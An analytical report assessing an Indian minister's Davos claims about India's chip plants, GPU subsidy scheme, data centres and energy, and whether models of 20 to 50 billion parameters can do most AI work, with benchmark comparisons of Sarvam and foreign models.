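Making a chip takes three stages, usually carried out by different companies. Designers use specialised software to work out the circuits. A fabrication plant, or fab, then prints the circuits onto a thin disc of silicon called a wafer. In the last stage, often called packaging, an assembly and testing plant cuts the wafer into chips, seals each in a package with electrical contacts, and checks that it works. Nvidia, the American company whose GPUs most AI developers use, owns no fabs. It designs its chips and pays TSMC, in Taiwan, to make them.

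Fabs differ mainly in how small they can make a transistor, the switch that circuits are built from. Engineers name each generation of manufacturing process in nanometres (nm), and a smaller number means more transistors in the same area. TSMC makes Nvidia's H100, a GPU from 2022 that developers still use widely, on a 4 nm process. Chips made at 28 nm first went on sale around 2011, and those made at 90 nm around 2004.

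### India's chip plants

The government has approved 12 manufacturing projects, with promised investment of ₹1.64 trillion, or about $18 billion at 90 rupees to the dollar. Nine of them are packaging plants, according to PMINDIA's July 2026 announcement, *Cabinet approves Semicon 2.0*. Of the other three, one will make silicon chips, one will make silicon carbide chips for high voltages, and one will make displays.

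The table shows nine of the 12. The products come mostly from the India Semiconductor Mission's *scheme statistics*, and the dates from its timeline and the slides in PIB's *Cabinet briefing* (2026).

| Project | Work | Main products | Progress in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micron, Sanand | Packaging | Memory modules, solid-state drives | In production since 28 February |
| Kaynes, Sanand | Packaging | Chips for power devices, cars and communications | In production since 31 March |
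| CG Semi, Sanand | Packaging | Chips for cars, industry and consumer goods | In production since 4 July |
| Tata, Assam | Packaging | Chips for cars and phones | Not yet in production in July |
| HCL-Foxconn, Jewar | Packaging | Chips that control displays | Broke ground in February |
| 3D Glass, Bhubaneswar | Advanced packaging | Glass bases that connect several chips | Broke ground in April |
| SICSEM, Bhubaneswar | Fabrication and packaging | Silicon carbide power chips | Signed its agreement with the mission in May |
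| Crystal Matrix, Dholera | Fabrication and packaging | Gallium nitride displays | Won approval in May |
| Tata, Dholera | Fabrication | Power-management, display and logic chips | Under construction |

By mid-September, five of the 12 were producing commercially, according to Hindustan Times' *PM says India-made chips have started reaching world* (2026). Some are still far from full output. *India's CG Semi starts chip production in Gujarat* (Stan, 2026) reported that CG Semi's $870 million plant would package 200 million chips a year at first. The official plan is for just over 4 billion, so the plant opened at about 5% of its planned capacity.

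Of the plants now operating, Micron's is the closest to the AI industry, because data centres need a great deal of memory. It shipped its first Indian-made modules on the day it opened, according to News On AIR's *PM Modi inaugurates Micron Technology's Semiconductor plant at Sanand in Gujarat* (2026). But the plant only assembles and tests memory chips, using wafers that Micron makes in other countries. Among the first ten projects, only 3D Glass has AI computing on its official list of uses, and its plant is still under construction.

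### The fab at Dholera

Tata's fab at Dholera, in Gujarat, matters most to India's claim on the chip layer. It accounts for ₹915 billion, or 56% of the investment promised for all 12 projects, but it had made nothing when Vaishnaw spoke at Davos. Tata plans to process 50,000 wafers a month there with technology from the Taiwanese company PSMC.

The Dholera plant is also late. At its ground-breaking ceremony in March 2024, Vaishnaw said that Micron's plant would deliver by December 2024 and that Dholera's first chip would come out in December 2026 (The Pioneer, *First chip from Tata's Dholera plant will be out in December 2026*, 2024). Micron started 14 months after its target date, and Vaishnaw now expects Dholera's first wafer in 2028 (Hindustan Times, *India's first wafer from Dholera semiconductor plant likely in 2028*, 2026). Delays of this length are common for a first fab. At an industry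 fair in September, Tata announced partnerships to speed up the work (Webindia123, *Global Partners line up for Tata Electronics' Dholera Fab*, 2026).

Dholera will probably start with older technology than expected. TrendForce's *Tata's India Fab Reportedly to Launch at 90nm Instead of 28nm* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that the plant will at first rely mainly on the 90 nm process. Tata replied that it had always meant to start at 55 and 90 nm and add 28 nm later. A PSMC spokesman said that partners usually transfer the oldest processes first, which is a sensible way to train a new workforce. Even 28 nm, the plant's most advanced process, is several generations behind the one TSMC uses for the H100.

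These older chips are still worth making because cars, phones and washing machines need them in huge numbers, and AI servers need them to manage power. Making them would also give India experience, since it has never run a large commercial fab and almost nobody starts with the most advanced chips. Dholera could make India a useful supplier of chips for ordinary electronics by 2030, but it won't supply processors for training AI.

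### Chip design

India is much stronger in design. Foreign companies, including Nvidia and Qualcomm, employ many chip designers in India, and according to the cabinet slides, engineers there now design 2 nm chips, which are more advanced than any GPU in the government's scheme. But the companies own these designs and decide where to have the chips made. India benefits from the wages and from the experience, which may later help Indian firms.

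Those firms are at an early stage. The government has given 105 start-ups and small companies access to design software and approved funding for 24 design projects. PIB's *Semiconductor and AI Revolution* (2026) reports that 75 institutions had sent 211 finished designs for manufacture by April 2026, and that factories had made seven chips, some on processes as fine as 12 nm. The number of designs is a poor measure of quality, because a student's test chip counts the same as a commercial processor. The training may matter more in the long run, since about 68,000 students have learned to use the software.

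In March 2025 the Press Information Bureau said that India aimed to develop its own GPU within three to five years, which means 2028 at the earliest. A foreign fab will have to make the chip unless its design suits a 28 nm process.

In July 2026 the cabinet approved ₹1.275 trillion (about $14 billion) for Semicon 2.0, the second round of support, up from ₹760 billion for the first. The new programme covers more fabs, finer processes, and the machines and chemicals that fabs use. Officials began taking applications online on 6 November, so its plants don't exist yet.

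### The shared GPU scheme

At Davos, Vaishnaw called the availability of GPUs "the biggest constraint" on spreading AI through India. His government is responding with a shared pool of GPUs under the IndiaAI Mission, a five-year programme with a budget of about ₹104 billion. Companies that rent out computing bid an hourly price to supply the GPUs, and officials appoint the successful bidders to a panel. Researchers, start-ups and public bodies apply for GPU time, and the government pays part of the cost.

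The suppliers own the GPUs, so the Press Information Bureau's statement in February that India had "acquired 38,000 GPUs" is misleading. Vaishnaw's word at Davos, "empaneled", is more accurate. Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026) lists Jio Platforms, Tata Communications and Yotta among the suppliers. In the first round of bidding, 12,896 of the 18,693 GPUs were H100s.

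| Date | GPUs in the scheme |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | 18,693 |
| July 2025 | 34,381 |
| March 2026 | 38,231 |
| June 2026 | More than 45,000 |

Some of these GPUs may not be running. In February 2025, a written reply to the Rajya Sabha (2025), the upper house of parliament, said that bidders had installed 14,461 of the first 18,693. Outlook Business' *Over 17,000 GPUs successfully installed Under Govt's IndiaAI Mission* later reported that only about 17,300 of the 34,333 approved by then were in place. The suppliers may have caught up since, but the number given on the panel is best read as an upper limit.

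The government has also ordered its own machine for a state data centre in Delhi, with a speed of about 1.1 exaflops, or 1.1 billion billion calculations a second. If that figure refers to the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI training, the machine would match about 1,100 H100s. That would be useful to ministries but would add little to the pool.

### Who uses the pool?

Vaishnaw told the panel that the facility was "available to the entire population". In practice, only 190 approved projects were using it in March 2026, according to *IndiaAI Mission onboards 38,231 GPUs, 190 projects approved* (2026). Government bodies ran 78 of them, and start-ups and small companies ran 46.

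By August, officials had approved 237 compute projects and granted them a total of 9.3 million GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one GPU working for one hour), according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). That is less than nine days of work for 45,000 GPUs running day and night.

The total probably leaves out the scheme's heaviest users. The government also supports 20 teams building AI models, 12 large and eight small, and lists them separately from the 237 projects. One of those teams, the start-up Sarvam, received 4,096 H100s for six months in 2025, or about 18 million GPU-hours. Adding that to the projects' 9.3 million gives 27 million, about 25 days of the present pool's full capacity. The other 19 teams will have used additional hours, but much of the pool must still serve the suppliers' other customers or sit idle.

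A senior official confirmed this in October. "There is not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now," he told Business Standard, explaining why the government would probably encourage suppliers to sell GPU time to customers anywhere in the world. The government plans to buy five years of time from the winning companies in the next round of bidding, which covers another 10,000 GPUs, and pass it on to applicants. This removes much of the suppliers' risk, but taxpayers will lose money if there aren't enough applicants to use the time.

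Two weeks later, the same newspaper, Business Standard, reported a shortage of GPUs. In *Artificial intelligence's next big bottleneck in India is a very small chip* (2026), founders and investors described waiting three to four months for them. Sheetal Lalwani of Juspay, a payments company, said that suppliers had promised his GPUs in three to six months and that he wished he could spend more on them.

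Both accounts can be true, because the buyers want different things. Juspay runs AI on machines it controls so that its costs don't rise with use, as they would if it rented by the hour. A robotics company in the article needs physical cards inside its robots, so it can't use a distant data centre instead. The scheme also requires an application, which may put off a firm in a hurry. Still, if some companies are queuing for chips while others can't sell time on theirs, the scheme is reaching too few of the people who need it, and adding GPUs to the panel won't fix that by itself.

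### Does computing cost a third of the usual price?

Vaishnaw said at Davos that the cost to users was "practically one-third" of that in most countries. This is roughly right for the price users pay, but the government's own comparison makes the scheme look better than it is.

The Press Information Bureau gives the price as ₹65 an hour, about 72 US cents. This is an average over every type of GPU in the scheme, and the government prices the H100 separately, as The Morung Express' *IndiaAI Mission* explains. The average is about a quarter of the $2.50 to $3 that the Bureau gave as the world price in March 2025, but a fair test would compare an H100 in India with an H100 elsewhere. Some of the other chips in the scheme are much cheaper. One official gave ₹57 an hour, before any subsidy, as an example of the lowest bid for an Intel chip.

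| H100, for one hour | Price |
|---|---|
| India, with subsidy (estimate) | $0.88 |
| Cheapest international provider | $1.49 |
| India, lowest bid before subsidy | $1.56 |
| Market median | $3.39 |
| Amazon, reserved in advance | $5.97 |
| Microsoft | $6.98 |

The first figure assumes that the subsidy lowers the H100's price by the same proportion as the average price, which falls from ₹115 to ₹65. The median comes from Narahari's *H100 Rental Price in September 2026* (2026), written for a company that rents out GPUs. The other international prices come from IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025), updated in October 2026.

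On these figures, an Indian researcher pays about a quarter of the median price and well over half of the cheapest provider's price. "One-third" is a reasonable summary of that range. But Vaishnaw's phrase "most of the countries" is odd, because computing is an international market. Amazon charges the same for a reserved H100 in every region that IntuitionLabs lists, and a customer in Nairobi can rent from the same cheap websites as one in New York.

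The discount has two sources. Suppliers' bids were already 42% below market prices on average, according to the reply to the Rajya Sabha, and the subsidy then cuts the remaining bill by a similar percentage. Taxpayers fund the subsidy, so the computing costs more than the third of the market price that users pay. The low bids may also be hard to sustain. Rental prices for the H100 rose by 40% during a rush for computing in 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, and Indian officials now want suppliers to charge foreign customers more so that the suppliers remain profitable.

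Sahdev (2026) objects to the spending itself. His opinion article, *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half*, cites an estimate that computing subsidies take more than 40% of the mission's budget. He argues that computing gets cheaper without any help from India, while nobody else will collect good data in Indian languages. The rise in rental prices counts against his claim about cheaper computing, at least for now. But that claim is stronger if computing is measured by the work done per hour, because newer chips and better software do more in an hour each year. And if GPUs in the scheme are going unused, the case for moving some of the money to data is strong.

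### Private data centres and foreign investment

Most of India's data centres are outside the scheme. Their total capacity, measured by the power they can supply to equipment, rose from 375 megawatts (MW) in 2020 to about 1,575 MW in 2026, according to PIB. They serve banks, shops, video services and government offices as well as AI.

By a rough calculation, all 45,000 GPUs in the scheme's pool would need about 63 MW, or 4% of the country's data-centre capacity. This assumes that each GPU uses as much power as an H100, which draws up to 700 watts, and that its share of the server, network and cooling roughly doubles that.

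Larger projects are planned. Google said in October 2025 that it would invest $15 billion over five years in an AI data-centre hub at Visakhapatnam, on the east coast, and two months later Microsoft promised to invest $17.5 billion in India over four years. The Indian groups Reliance, Yotta and Larsen & Toubro also have AI projects, all based on Nvidia's chips, according to Business Standard's *From Reliance to Sarvam, Nvidia sits at the heart of India's AI* (2026). The 1,575 MW already installed is a much better guide to where India stands now than the investment totals, because companies will spend that money over several years and part of it will go on land, staff and cables.

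### Computing power in India, the United States and China

The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States had about three quarters of the computing power in the world's AI supercomputers and China had about 15%. India shared the remaining tenth with Europe, Japan, the Gulf states and everyone else. The estimate covered only a minority of these supercomputers, and it may understate China's share because Chinese firms disclose less. But it would have to have missed an implausible amount of Indian computing power for India to be close to either country.

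OpenAI uses a campus in Abilene, Texas, designed for about 1,200 MW, roughly three quarters of the capacity of all India's data centres combined.

India has enough GPUs to train a good model. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, used about 2.8 million GPU-hours for the main training of its V3 model, which impressed the industry when it came out in December 2024. In principle, India's pool could supply that many in under three days. However, the pool belongs to about 15 companies and is spread across many buildings, while the GPUs in a large training run have to exchange results constantly over very fast connections. A developer therefore needs several thousand GPUs in one place, as Sarvam had, and the national total matters much less.

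### Energy and water

If all of India's data centres ran at full capacity all year, they would use about 14 terawatt-hours of electricity. That is less than 1% of what the country generates, so AI isn't straining the national supply. Data-centre capacity grew by about 27% a year between 2020 and 2026. At the same rate it would pass 4,000 MW in 2030, still a small share of a growing power system. Projects by Google, Reliance and others could push it well above that if they go ahead on time.

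Problems with electricity supply are more likely to be local. A large data centre needs as much electricity as a town, delivered to one site without interruption, and new power lines and substations can take longer to build than the data centre. India is adding solar power quickly, but data centres also run at night, so operators need batteries or another source. The companies that sign contracts first will get the best sites. Business Standard warned in October that larger companies could tie up data-centre space and power even if chips become easier to buy, which would hurt the start-ups the shared scheme is meant to help.

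Many data centres cool their equipment by evaporating water, and much of India's capacity is in cities that have run short of it, including Chennai in 2019 and Bengaluru in 2024. Operators can cool with air or recycle water in closed loops, but this often takes more electricity, especially in a hot climate.

Data centres in India may also face local opposition. Smith told the Davos panel that American communities had blocked $98 billion of private investment in data centres in one quarter of 2025. He said residents wanted to know whether their electricity would cost more and whether the water pressure in their showers would fall. Indians have at least as much reason to ask, since many already have power cuts and rely on tankers for water.

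The government hopes nuclear power will eventually help, because reactors run day and night and emit little carbon. In December 2025, parliament passed a law that lets private companies build and operate nuclear plants, ending a state monopoly dating from the 1960s. The change could attract investors who need steady power for data centres. But reactors take many years to plan and build, so new ones will add nothing to the energy layer before the 2030s.

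### Working on a layer and leading in it

Vaishnaw was right that India is working on chips, data centres and energy. His claim of "very good progress" is fair for data centres and chip packaging, but too generous for chip fabrication, where the main project is about 18 months behind schedule.

Neither claim puts India in the first group, because many countries work on the same layers. Malaysia has packaged chips since the 1970s and does so on a far larger scale than India, and a Malaysian company is a technology partner in the Kaynes plant. On the same panel, Al-Falih said that Saudi Arabia was manufacturing servers, building data centres and powering them with renewable energy. If the first group consisted of every country that works on all the layers, it would be large, and it might still leave out Denmark, which ranks second on the IMF's index but makes very few chips.

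If the first group means the leading countries, India's record on chips, data centres and energy is evidence against including it. Its most advanced fab will open with processes that were new around 2004, and its data centres run on GPUs that foreign companies design and make. India has exceptional chip designers, but foreign companies own most of the valuable work.

Vaishnaw could reply that no country leads in everything. The United States is in the first group even though it relies on Taiwan to make most of its best AI chips, so India shouldn't need its own TSMC to qualify. But the United States makes up for its weakness in fabrication by leading in chip design, data centres and models. India would need a comparable strength, and of Vaishnaw's five layers, only models and applications are left to provide it.

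## Can models of 20 to 50 billion parameters do most of the work?

Models of this size can do a lot of ordinary work, and the best of them now match much larger models on many tests. But no published study seems to support Vaishnaw's figure of 95%. The best small models also come from China and the United States, so his argument supports the usefulness of small models more than it supports India's claim to be a first-rank AI nation.

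### The steps of the argument

Vaishnaw made his case in pieces during the Davos panel. Put together from Digital Watch's transcript, it runs as follows:

1. Models of 20 or 50 billion parameters can do 95% of the work.
2. They are cheap to run. A 50-billion-parameter model needs one GPU, and a 30-billion one, "absolutely good for 80% of your work", needs none.
3. Returns come from using the cheapest solution that does the job.
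4. Very large models therefore bring little advantage, and the companies building them may go bankrupt.

The conclusion also assumes that the work small models can't do is worth little, which he didn't say. If the remaining 5% includes designing drugs or finding flaws in a bank's software, a company that can do that work might earn more than all the companies doing the other 95%.

His percentages aren't quite consistent either. If a 30-billion-parameter model can do 80% of the work, a comparable 20-billion-parameter model can't do 95%. He probably meant that several models of up to 50 billion parameters could together do 95%.

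### Where does the 95% come from?

Accounts differ on what the 95% refers to. On the panel, he said small models could do 95% of "the work". Lokmat Times reported this as 95% of "AI use cases". News On AIR's *Future of AI will be shaped by smaller, efficient models* (2026), which covers an interview he gave in Davos, reports him as saying that small models already handle nearly 95% of AI work worldwide.

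These are different claims. Suppose a bank uses AI for 20 purposes, and small models are good enough for 19 of them, or 95% of its use cases. If the twentieth is writing software, and it takes half of the bank's AI spending, small models cover only half of the work by value. The News On AIR version, which is about what people use now, is hard to believe because hundreds of millions of people use chatbots whose makers don't publish the size of their models. Vaishnaw gave no source for the panel version.

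The closest published estimates are lower. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), a position paper from Nvidia researchers, examines three open-source AI agents, which are programs that use a model to carry out a task in several steps. It estimates how many of their calls to a large model a specialised small one could handle reliably.

| Agent | What it does | Calls a small model could handle |
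|---|---|---|
| Cradle | Operates ordinary computer programs by looking at the screen | 70% |
| MetaGPT | Imitates a software company, with a model in each role | 60% |
| Open Operator | Automates office workflows | 40% |

The researchers based these estimates on their judgement of how the agents work and didn't test them by swapping the models. They counted most models below 10 billion parameters as small, so Vaishnaw's larger models should manage a higher share, and small models have improved since 2025. The figure for a 50-billion-parameter model today could be well above 70%, but nobody has shown that it is 95%.

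A model that gets 95% of the steps right may still fail at much of the work. If a task takes ten steps, any mistake ruins it, and mistakes are independent, the model has about a 60% chance of finishing correctly (0.95^10). With 20 steps, the chance falls to 36%. Agents can catch some of their own mistakes, but small weaknesses still greatly reduce success on long tasks.

### What can one GPU run?

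The claims about hardware are easier to check. The memory a model takes up depends on how many bits the computer uses to store each parameter:

memory in gigabytes (GB) = parameters in billions × bits per parameter / 8

Developers commonly release models with 16-bit parameters. Rounding these to 8 or 4 bits saves memory but usually makes the model slightly less accurate.

| Parameters | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits |
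|---|---|---|---|
| 20 billion | 40 GB | 20 GB | 10 GB |
| 30 billion | 60 GB | 30 GB | 15 GB |
| 50 billion | 100 GB | 50 GB | 25 GB |
| 105 billion | 210 GB | 105 GB | 53 GB |
| 1 trillion | 2,000 GB | 1,000 GB | 500 GB |

The standard H100 has 80 GB of memory, and Nvidia's newer RTX Pro 6000 has 96 GB. A 50-billion-parameter model is too big for either card at 16 bits per parameter, but at 8 bits it fits on either one with at least 30 GB to spare.

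Vaishnaw was therefore right about the single GPU, and even a little cautious. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, had quoted test results five months before Davos for an OpenAI model of about 120 billion parameters that ran on one H100. In November 2026 the Bengaluru start-up Sarvam released a compressed version of its 105-billion-parameter model that takes up 65 GB and runs on one RTX Pro 6000, according to Kanchwala, in *India’s Sarvam AI Launches Upgraded 105B Model*. (The table gives 53 GB, but 4-bit formats also store scaling factors, and developers often keep sensitive parts of a model at higher precision.)

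Running a model for one person is much easier than running it for many people at once, because each conversation needs its own working memory. ApX's *Sarvam-30B*, an online hardware calculator, gives 19 kilobytes per token (a word or part of one) for Sarvam's smaller model. A user with 8,000 tokens of text therefore needs about 0.15 GB. Two hundred such users need 30 GB, twice the size of the model itself at 4 bits, and they also share the GPU's processing power.

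### Does a 30-billion-parameter model need a GPU?

Memory isn't the obstacle. ApX puts the total for Sarvam's 30-billion-parameter model at about 17.5 GB for one user at 4 bits, which a good laptop can hold. Speed is the difficulty. To produce each token, the computer has to read from memory all the parameters it is using, which sets a limit:

tokens per second ≤ GB read from memory per second / GB of parameters in use

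An ordinary desktop processor reads roughly 90 GB a second. Running a model with 15 GB of parameters, it can produce at most six tokens a second, about as fast as many people read. An H100 reads about 3,350 GB a second, so its limit is above 200 tokens a second. Six tokens a second is tolerable for a short answer, but many current models write out long reasoning before they reply. At that speed, 3,000 tokens of reasoning would take more than eight minutes.

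Sarvam's model avoids most of the delay because it is a mixture of experts. Its layers contain 128 groups of parameters, called experts, and the model uses only a few of them for each token. It has 32 billion parameters but uses 2.4 billion for each token. All 32 billion have to be in memory, but at 4 bits per parameter the computer reads only about 1.2 GB for each token, which raises the desktop processor's limit from six tokens a second to 75.

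So a 30-billion-parameter model of the right design can serve one person without a GPU. A company answering thousands of calls at once needs more speed, since callers won't wait eight minutes for a reply. Sarvam AI's *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B* describes running the smaller model on a MacBook, whose chip has a GPU built in, but also describes extensive tuning for H100s. NVIDIA helped with that tuning, which was meant to meet strict limits on how long users should wait, and says the work made the model four times as fast on its newest GPUs as it had been on H100s.

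Mixture-of-experts models also make "20 or 50 billion parameters" an unclear measure. Sarvam's larger model has twice the parameters of Vaishnaw's upper limit, but it uses only about 10 billion for each token, so it does less arithmetic per token than a conventional 20-billion-parameter model. Total parameters determine how much memory a buyer needs, while the number used per token has more effect on speed and the cost of each answer.

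### The evidence for small models

Small models improved a lot in the months after Davos. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, combines many tests into a single score called the Intelligence Index. In April, its *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (2026) reported that Qwen3.5 27B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored 42. This matched the score of GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model the previous summer, at medium reasoning effort. Google's Gemma 4 31B scored 39, matching GPT-5 at low effort.

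*Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* (Willison, 2026) compares the next Qwen model, which has 27 billion parameters, with two Chinese models that scored just one point more. Those models have 753 billion and 1.7 trillion parameters, 28 and 63 times as many. Willison called the small model "truly astonishing". On this evidence, Vaishnaw's general point was stronger in August than when he made it.

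People's preferences show something similar. A chart in Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4* reports Elo scores, which are ratings based on head-to-head comparisons, of 1451 for the 31-billion-parameter Gemma and 1354 for OpenAI's 120-billion-parameter open model. On the usual Elo formula, that 97-point gap means the smaller model should win about 64% of the time.

Small models do best on narrow, repetitive jobs. The Nvidia paper cites xLAM-2-8B, a model of 8 billion parameters that beat GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 at calling software tools in the right format. According to the paper, serving a model of 7 billion parameters costs 10 to 30 times less than serving one of 70 to 175 billion. A company that sorts a million invoices a month has little reason to pay for a larger, general-purpose model.

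The usual objection to small models is that a large model of the same generation will do better on any language task, because performance rises with size. The Nvidia researchers reply that a company can train a small model further on its own task, sometimes in a few GPU-hours, which comparisons of general-purpose models don't account for. This reply is convincing for invoices but weaker for work that changes every day, because the company can't collect examples of problems it hasn't met yet.

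*Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025), a survey of the research, recommends using small models by default for agents and large ones for the hardest cases, such as long chains of reasoning and decisions that affect safety. This could save a great deal of money, but a country that did this would still need access to a large model.

Small models also get some of their quality from large ones. DeepSeek trained a family of models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on answers from its much larger R1. Google describes Gemma 4 as built from the research and technology behind Gemini 3, its flagship model at the time. If every developer took Vaishnaw's advice and stopped building large models, small ones would probably improve more slowly.

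### Where the strongest models lead

Results differ on long professional tasks. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which are also among the strongest models, scored about 21%. A model of 30 billion parameters would very likely score even lower.

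The best model tested fell short on more than half of these projects, so no model of any size can do 95% of freelance work to a professional standard. Vaishnaw's 95% makes sense only as a share of the work companies already give to AI, and that share will shrink as the strongest models make harder work possible.

Mathematics is the extreme case. In the same month Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859. Hardly any company needs such a proof, but companies do need new drugs, materials and chip designs, and one good result of that kind can be worth more than millions of routine answers.

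Size is a less reliable guide to performance in programming. SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix real faults in software. In Sarvam's published comparisons, GLM 4.7 Flash, a Chinese model of about 30 billion parameters, scored 59.2, ahead of Sarvam's own 105-billion-parameter model at 45.0 but behind Anthropic's older Claude 4 Sonnet at 66.6. A well-trained small model can beat a larger one that is less well trained. Anthropic and OpenAI don't publish the size of their best models, so outsiders can't tell how much of their lead comes from parameters and how much from better data and training.

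### Is the cheapest model the best investment?

A cheap model gives the best return only if its mistakes cost little. Suppose a bank's small model costs 0.1 cents per customer enquiry and resolves 90% of them, while a large one costs 3 cents and resolves 95%. Each unresolved enquiry costs $2 in employee time. Including that time, the small model costs 20.1 cents per enquiry and the large one 13 cents, even though the large one is 30 times as expensive to run. If the bank trains the small model further and it resolves 94%, its cost falls to 12.1 cents, making it cheaper than the large one.

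With these numbers, the small model is the better choice if its accuracy is within about one and a half percentage points of the large model's. For a translation app, where a mistake does little harm, it could be much less accurate and still be the better choice. A hospital reading scans would want the more accurate model at almost any price.

Large models aren't always expensive, either. Sarvam AI's *Sarvam-105B* lists an introductory price of ₹10 (about 11 US cents) per million input tokens and ₹25 (about 28 cents) per million output tokens. DeepSeek's V4 Flash has about three times as many parameters but costs a similar amount, 14 and 27 cents, according to Willison, who thought it might be the best value available.

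(Kanchwala repeats a claim that Sarvam's ₹25 is about 15 cents. That is roughly the average price for a mix of three input tokens to one output token, the proportion Artificial Analysis uses when it compares prices.)

### Might the makers of large models go bankrupt?

Vaishnaw's warning was reasonable when he gave it. OpenAI took in about $4.3 billion in the first half of 2025 and made an operating loss of nearly $8 billion. A company can sustain such losses only while investors expect much larger profits later.

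But sales were growing fast. By the end of 2025 OpenAI's revenue was running at more than $20 billion a year. In February 2026, three weeks after the panel, Anthropic said its annual rate was $14 billion and raised another $30 billion from investors. Customers evidently thought large models were worth paying for, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that such models bring little advantage. Fast growth doesn't guarantee a profit, since the cost of training and running the models grows too.

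Some developers are also much less likely than others to go bankrupt. Google's parent company, Alphabet, made a profit of about $100 billion in 2024, mostly from advertising, and can pay for large models out of its other businesses. OpenAI and Anthropic depend far more on selling AI.

A developer of large models could fail because it spent too much on them, even if the models were useful, so its failure wouldn't show that small models are enough. Many railway companies went bankrupt in the nineteenth century after borrowing too much, and trains kept running on their tracks under new owners.

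### India's own models

When Vaishnaw spoke of India's "bouquet" of models at Davos, the best-known one in his size range was Sarvam M, a 23.6-billion-parameter model that Sarvam had built on one from the French company Mistral. Analytics India Magazine's *India to See Up To $150 Bn AI Infrastructure Investments in 2026* reported that week that the government would unveil the main Indian-trained models at the February summit in Delhi, with Sarvam and BharatGen expected to be ready.

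Sarvam announced two models there and released their parameters in March. It trained both from scratch in India, on GPUs from the government's scheme. It used 16 trillion tokens of text for the smaller model and 12 trillion for the larger, with a substantial share in the ten most widely spoken Indian languages. BharatGen, a publicly funded group led by the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay, presented Param2, a mixture of experts with 17 billion parameters that covers 22 Indian languages.

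Training a model of 105 billion parameters from scratch is an achievement that few countries outside the United States and China have matched. It requires a team that can collect the data, keep thousands of GPUs working together and correct the model's behaviour afterwards. Sarvam now has that experience and can use it again.

Artificial Analysis' *Sarvam 105B and Sarvam 30B* (2026) tested both in April on the same index as the Qwen and Gemma models, with less impressive results.

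| Model | Developer | Parameters | Score, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 27B | Alibaba, China | 27 billion | 42 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Google, United States | 31 billion | 39 |
| gpt-oss-120B | OpenAI, United States | About 120 billion | 33 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | Z.ai, China | About 30 billion | 30 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | Z.ai, China | 106 billion | 23 |
| Sarvam 105B | Sarvam, India | 106 billion | 18 |
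| Sarvam 30B | Sarvam, India | 32 billion | 12 |
| Sarvam M | Sarvam, India | 23.6 billion | 8 |

Qwen3.5 27B, the Chinese model at the top, has about a quarter as many parameters as Sarvam 105B, the larger Sarvam model, and more than twice its score. The comparison is slightly unfair because Qwen3.5 27B uses all its parameters for each token, while Sarvam 105B uses about 10 billion. But gpt-oss-120B uses only about 5 billion for each token and still scored 33.

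In Sarvam's own tests, its larger model, Sarvam 105B, had been almost level with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. It scored 78.7 against 80.1 on difficult science questions, and 68.3 against 65.8 on customer-service tasks. Artificial Analysis got different results partly because it chose different tests. These include hard programming tasks, on which Sarvam 105B succeeded 1.5% of the time and GLM-4.5-Air 20.5%, and a test of factual knowledge that subtracts wrong answers from right ones and lets a model decline to answer. Sarvam 105B scored −60 on the knowledge test because it tended to guess instead of declining.

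That weakness matters for the uses Vaishnaw has in mind, because someone has to check the answers of a model that invents them, and the checking can cost more than a better model would. But Sarvam 105B beat GLM-4.5-Air on tool-use tasks and realistic office work, which are closer to what most companies would use it for.

### Indian languages

Sarvam's strongest claim is about Indian languages. It translated 110 English questions into 22 of them, in both native and Roman script, and compared its models' answers with those of other models. Sarvam 105B won 90% of the comparisons and the smaller model won 89%. Including Roman script was a good idea, because many Indians use it to type messages in Hindi or Tamil. But questions first written in English may be less typical of what a farmer in Odisha would ask.

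Sarvam's test is also relevant to the argument about size, because the company used large American models to check its work even though it specialises in Indian languages. It used Google's Gemini 3 to judge the answers and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 to write the reference answers for the judge.

Sarvam has also made its models cheaper to use in these languages. Models process text as tokens, and most foreign models split Indian words into many small ones. If one model needs six tokens for an Odia word and another needs two, the second does a third of the processing for that word. Sarvam designed its method of splitting text for all 22 languages, and the reduction in tokens is greatest in the less common ones, such as Santali and Manipuri. Foreign developers could do the same but have less reason to.

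### The November upgrade and actual use

On 22 November 2026 Sarvam replaced the parameters of its larger model. In the company's tests, the average score on eight tests of conversational agents rose from 42.6 to 73.9, and the score for Indian languages rose from 30.1 to 79.1 (葉, 2026, *印度 Sarvam AI 發表升級版開源模型 單張顯卡即可運行*). The old language score is surprisingly low for a model that had won 90% of its comparisons in the spring, which shows how much such results depend on the test.

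According to the figures in Kanchwala's article, the new average is almost level with Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite (74.0) and well above OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna (66.3). Both are the cheaper models in their companies' ranges, and Sarvam places its own model in the "Flash-Lite" class. These scores would make Sarvam competitive in the market for cheap, fast models, where Vaishnaw thinks the returns are.

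Foreign developers are improving too. In late November, three of the four leading open-weight models of 4 to 40 billion parameters were Chinese, two from Alibaba and one from Nanbeige, and the fourth came from the American company Thinking Machines, according to Artificial Analysis' *Vergleich kleiner KI-Modelle mit offenen Gewichten (4B-40B)*.

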